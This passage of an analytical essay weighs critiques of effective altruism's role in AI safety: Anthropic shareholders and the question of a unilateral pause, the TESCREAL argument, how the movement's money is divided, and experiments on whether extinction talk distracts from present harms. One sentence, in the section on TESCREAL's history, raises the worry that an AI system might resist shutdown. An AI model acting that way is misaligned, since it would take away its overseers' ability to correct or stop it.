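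Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that equity in an AI company does not keep every employee quiet. Goertzel, an AI researcher, reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon left two months before his equity vested. He presents Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who joined the industry and later went public with the help of the movement's network. Even if this account is right, Coxon gave up a great deal of money to warn people. It would also mean that working at two AI companies had not changed his mind.

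Funding and staff from the movement have not stopped organisations from criticising Anthropic either. The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. In November 2026, METR, which has hired from several of the movement's organisations, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

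METR's criticism suggests a subtler bias, in which a company can warn loudly about AI in general and still be too optimistic about its own systems. Public warnings are weaker evidence of candour than an internal report that might delay a product, and outsiders rarely see those reports in full.

### Do the ties make members oppose a halt?

A person can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still want their own company to continue. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% while Anthropic competes. If Anthropic stopped competing and less careful rivals hired its staff, the risk might rise to 21%. If its exit slowed the race or frightened governments into acting, the risk might fall to 18%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and a shareholder has a financial reason to prefer the first.

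Members and funders have taken positions that fit this distinction. They are often willing to support a pause that binds everyone, but much less willing to demand that one company stop alone.

| Person or group | A pause or limit for all companies | One company stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2023 | Would have the world pause if it were up to him | Less sure about a partial pause |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Supports the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence | Not now, though Anthropic may one day have to leave the race |
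| Scott Alexander, 2026 | Supports | Opposes campaigns that mainly demand it |
| Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Want governments to develop the tools for it | The letter does not ask for it |

Tallinn signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, two years after leading Anthropic's first investment round. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. When a reader asked Carlsmith about the statement, he had not signed it. He wanted to think through the condition about public support first, and said he might still sign.

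The sharpest disagreement is among people close to the movement. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander objected to a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people who may be building something that could kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. Hiscott and Hendrycks support the second claim in *AISN #81* (2026), where they describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation. Coxon himself suggested measures as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, according to Geudens in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

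Anthropic's conduct as a company fits the critics' prediction better than its employees' statements do. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* complained that the company's head of communications kept warning about overregulation, and that Anthropic had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he wasn't sure a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. However, Dario Amodei has publicly called for coordination to slow AI progress.

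Opposing one bill is weaker evidence that the movement is too close to AI companies. *Transformer*'s *AI populism's safety problem* criticised a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, economic redistribution and electricity prices. Coefficient is *Transformer*'s main funder, so a critic could read the article as the movement defending the industry. But someone who wants a pause could think this bill is badly written, since it ties AI safety to unrelated demands.

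Members could therefore oppose a unilateral halt because of money or because of an honest judgement about rivals. Researchers could test this by asking members who own shares in AI companies, and otherwise similar members who don't, whether Anthropic should stop on its own. Ideally, they would ask the same people before they join an AI company and again once they own shares, because optimists are more likely to take the job.

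### Whether both charges can be true

Wang accuses effective altruists of organising a campaign to slow AI down, while Williams says they are too tied to the industry to stop it. If both mean that money has distorted members' estimates of the danger, Wang's criticism implies that the estimates are too high and Williams's that they are too low, so they cannot both be right about the same person.

The charges are easier to reconcile if they concern different beliefs. Donors who fear AI could lead members to overestimate the danger, while shares in Anthropic could lead them to overestimate the good it does. Someone with both biases would say that AI may kill everyone, so a careful company must stay at the forefront. Critics on the left think this combination is good for business. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that a technology powerful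 enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth enormous investment.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that AI companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. The 2010 blog post and the shared house embarrass Anthropic's founders, but they also support Alexander's point, because they show that the founders moved in circles worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. Alexander adds that experts without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate a year earlier was about 5%.

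The founders' early fears are a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, but they don't show whether Anthropic makes the world safer by continuing to build AI. Its shareholders are among the least independent judges of that question.

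## Critics who say AI risk serves the wealthy and hides present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think effective altruists have far more in common with the people racing to build AI than their public quarrels suggest. In a 2024 paper they argue that both groups inherited their vision of the future from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Other critics on the left say the movement gives very rich people a moral excuse for their wealth and draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

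### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because the people they were writing about were often involved in several movements at once. In the Truthdig article *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

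| Letters | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| E | Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines will improve themselves until they far surpass people |
| C | Cosmism (its modern form) | Settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| R | Rationalism | Learn to reason better, as the rationalist community tries to |
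| EA | Effective altruism | Use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Make improving the long-term future a key moral priority |

The historical claim is that transhumanism links two waves of eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish these waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. The first grew out of Francis Galton's work in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to change human traits within a single generation. The link is that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, who supported eugenics, popularised the word in a 1957 essay.

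Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' attitudes survived along with their ideas. They quote offensive statements by prominent figures and point to a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work they consider racist. In their view, the effort to build AGI continues the eugenicists' search for a superior being.

They say this effort causes several kinds of harm. Engineers can properly test a system built for a particular job, but not one that is supposed to do everything. Such systems also use enormous resources, and marginalised people suffer much of the resulting harm. They also say companies avoid responsibility by describing their products as if they were people, and by calling themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, states most directly that discriminatory attitudes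 lead to systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power.

### What the history can establish

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented, but the later steps in the argument are weaker. Quotations show that some influential people hold discriminatory views, but they do not show how common those views are among effective altruists. Critics can fairly accuse at least some effective altruists of fixating on IQ, since the Centre for Effective Altruism once drafted a scheme that awarded points for an IQ above 120.

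The claim that these attitudes produce harmful AI has the least support. Victor Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) describes hiring algorithms and automated social services that discriminated against women and racial minorities long before generative AI became common. Organisations can evidently build biased systems without wanting to create a superior being. A better test would compare the products of companies with strong ties to these ideologies to those of companies with weak ties.

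Even a complete history of these ideas could not show whether AI is dangerous, because an argument can be sound whoever first made it. The worry that an AI system might resist shutdown does not depend on the belief that clever people are worth more than others. It also has other sources, including Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

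The argument about testing does not depend on the history either. Someone who knows nothing about Galton could accept that nobody can test a system with no defined purpose, and many AI safety researchers already say that no company knows how to make superintelligence safe.

### Seven beliefs or one ideology

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, for example that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space.

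People within the bundle also disagree. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cost lives. Ben Goertzel, whom Torres calls the leading modern Cosmist, has accused effective altruists of manipulating the media. Torres replies that the two camps imagine much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. But that difference determines whether they want anyone to build AGI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

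More fundamentally, Torres worries that longtermism could excuse almost anything. If the worst part of extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born, sacrificing people alive today to prevent it might seem reasonable. Brennan answers that members treat such conclusions as paradoxes to avoid, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. Brennan thinks the dispute is really about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within decades will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

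Brennan is right about people who think the risk is high. But for people who accept an estimate as low as Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1%, whether AI safety should take priority over bed nets depends on the philosophical question of whether future people count.

### Wealth, luxury and the word "cult"

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. That motive is hard to establish. Effective altruism can make a large fortune look virtuous, since it has encouraged people to earn a lot and give it away. But a rich person who only wanted an excuse could find a cheaper one, and some of Silicon Valley's richest investors are among the movement's fiercest opponents.

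In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary endorses the criticism that longtermists indulge their donors' fantasies while ignoring where the donors' money came from, although she thinks it doesn't go far enough. She made a related charge about philosophers in a 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. FTX is the best evidence for the point about donors, because Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about him years before the fraud came to light.

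These critics share few of the Trump administration's reasons for disliking effective altruism. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) ridicules the idea that Silicon Valley has any "far-left" billionaires. He attributes Trump's anger to a fall in chip stocks after Dario Amodei talked about the need to "pace" AI development.

Torres combines several factual claims with the charge that effective altruism is "a dangerous cult". The claims vary in how well anyone can check them:

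- Effective Ventures bought a manor house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. This is a matter of record, and members questioned the purchase on their own forum.
- MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book. Torres's source is an unnamed whistleblower at a publicity firm, so readers cannot easily check the figure.
- MacAskill and others deliberately spread a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly. Bankman-Fried's $35 million penthouse shows that the story was false, but not that the people who repeated it knew.

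Calling effective altruism a cult adds little unless the critic defines the term. The movement lacks some of the usual signs, since it has no single leader and many members leave. It partly shows others, such as some members' fear of criticising their funders. Better protection for critics could reduce that fear, but calling the whole movement a cult makes the problem harder to discuss.

### Where the money goes

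In his reply to the critics, Singer writes that donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 people. That total doesn't show how the movement now divides its money.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, examines Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. Of about $840 million, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. That year may not be representative, since Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Still, defenders of effective altruism can no longer assume that most of the money goes to the world's poorest people.

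Davis also argues that much of the AI money stays within the community, paying for members' conferences, fellowships and think tanks. This is largely true of the specialist nonprofits, but it is a fault only if their work isn't useful. Davis doubts that it is useful, for three reasons.

The first reason is that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, so the problem fails the movement's own test of tractability. A donor could reply that research is how people find such a plan. The second is that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth over a trillion dollars, but that figure mostly reflects what investors expect AI products to earn, not spending on safety. The third is harder to dismiss, because some safety research, including work on training models with human feedback, has also made AI systems more capable. Donors who funded safety research may therefore have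 helped companies build products the donors fear.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That November, at an AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris suggested that a woman also faces an existential threat when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

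*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. For the claim to hold, such talk must first cause something, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that effect must then reduce work on present harms. The first step is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. The second is plausible in some cases, such as when executives discuss only hypothetical future systems while resisting regulation of current ones.

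Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Two other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

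The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Bold marks effects that stayed statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** (first) | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** (first) | +0.12 |
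| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophic risk more seriously, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased that worry. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

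The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop even half as large as the earlier one is unlikely among its participants. However, the third experiment included no Britons, so it could not show whether they had reacted differently.

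A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion. Reading five headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage, and people can rate every risk highly because they don't have to give anything up to worry about one more. A foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a full calendar has to choose which risks to address.

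Talk of extinction may not draw much public attention anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

### Money, research and lawmakers' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. There is much less evidence on these effects.

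Gebru told Truthdig that people with these views used to be easy to avoid, but are now behind so much of the funding and so many of the large companies in AI that they are "preventing me from doing my job". Her experience is evidence of pressure on her field, but it can't show how much money work on bias would otherwise have received. Within effective altruism, spending on AI is more likely to reduce funding for global health than for work on bias, because Coefficient Giving weighs AI against causes such as malaria.

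Experts still worry about AI risks other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities got 21.6%. However, a five-year horizon favours present harms, and researchers' worries may differ from what funders pay them to study.

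*WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) finds that academic and public debate mostly concerns "strong" narratives about AI. But that category includes any account of AI as a powerful transformative force, not only predictions of extinction, so the finding can't show how much of the debate is about extinction.

Policymakers have addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. Victor Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and independent audits, with California's SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order, but the order still covered civil rights and lost jobs as well as biosecurity and the training of powerful models.

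A harm named in an order may not get equal time or enforcement. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Comparing the hearings, enforcement staff and budgets for each kind of harm before and after extinction became a common topic in 2023 would show whether policymakers have been distracted.
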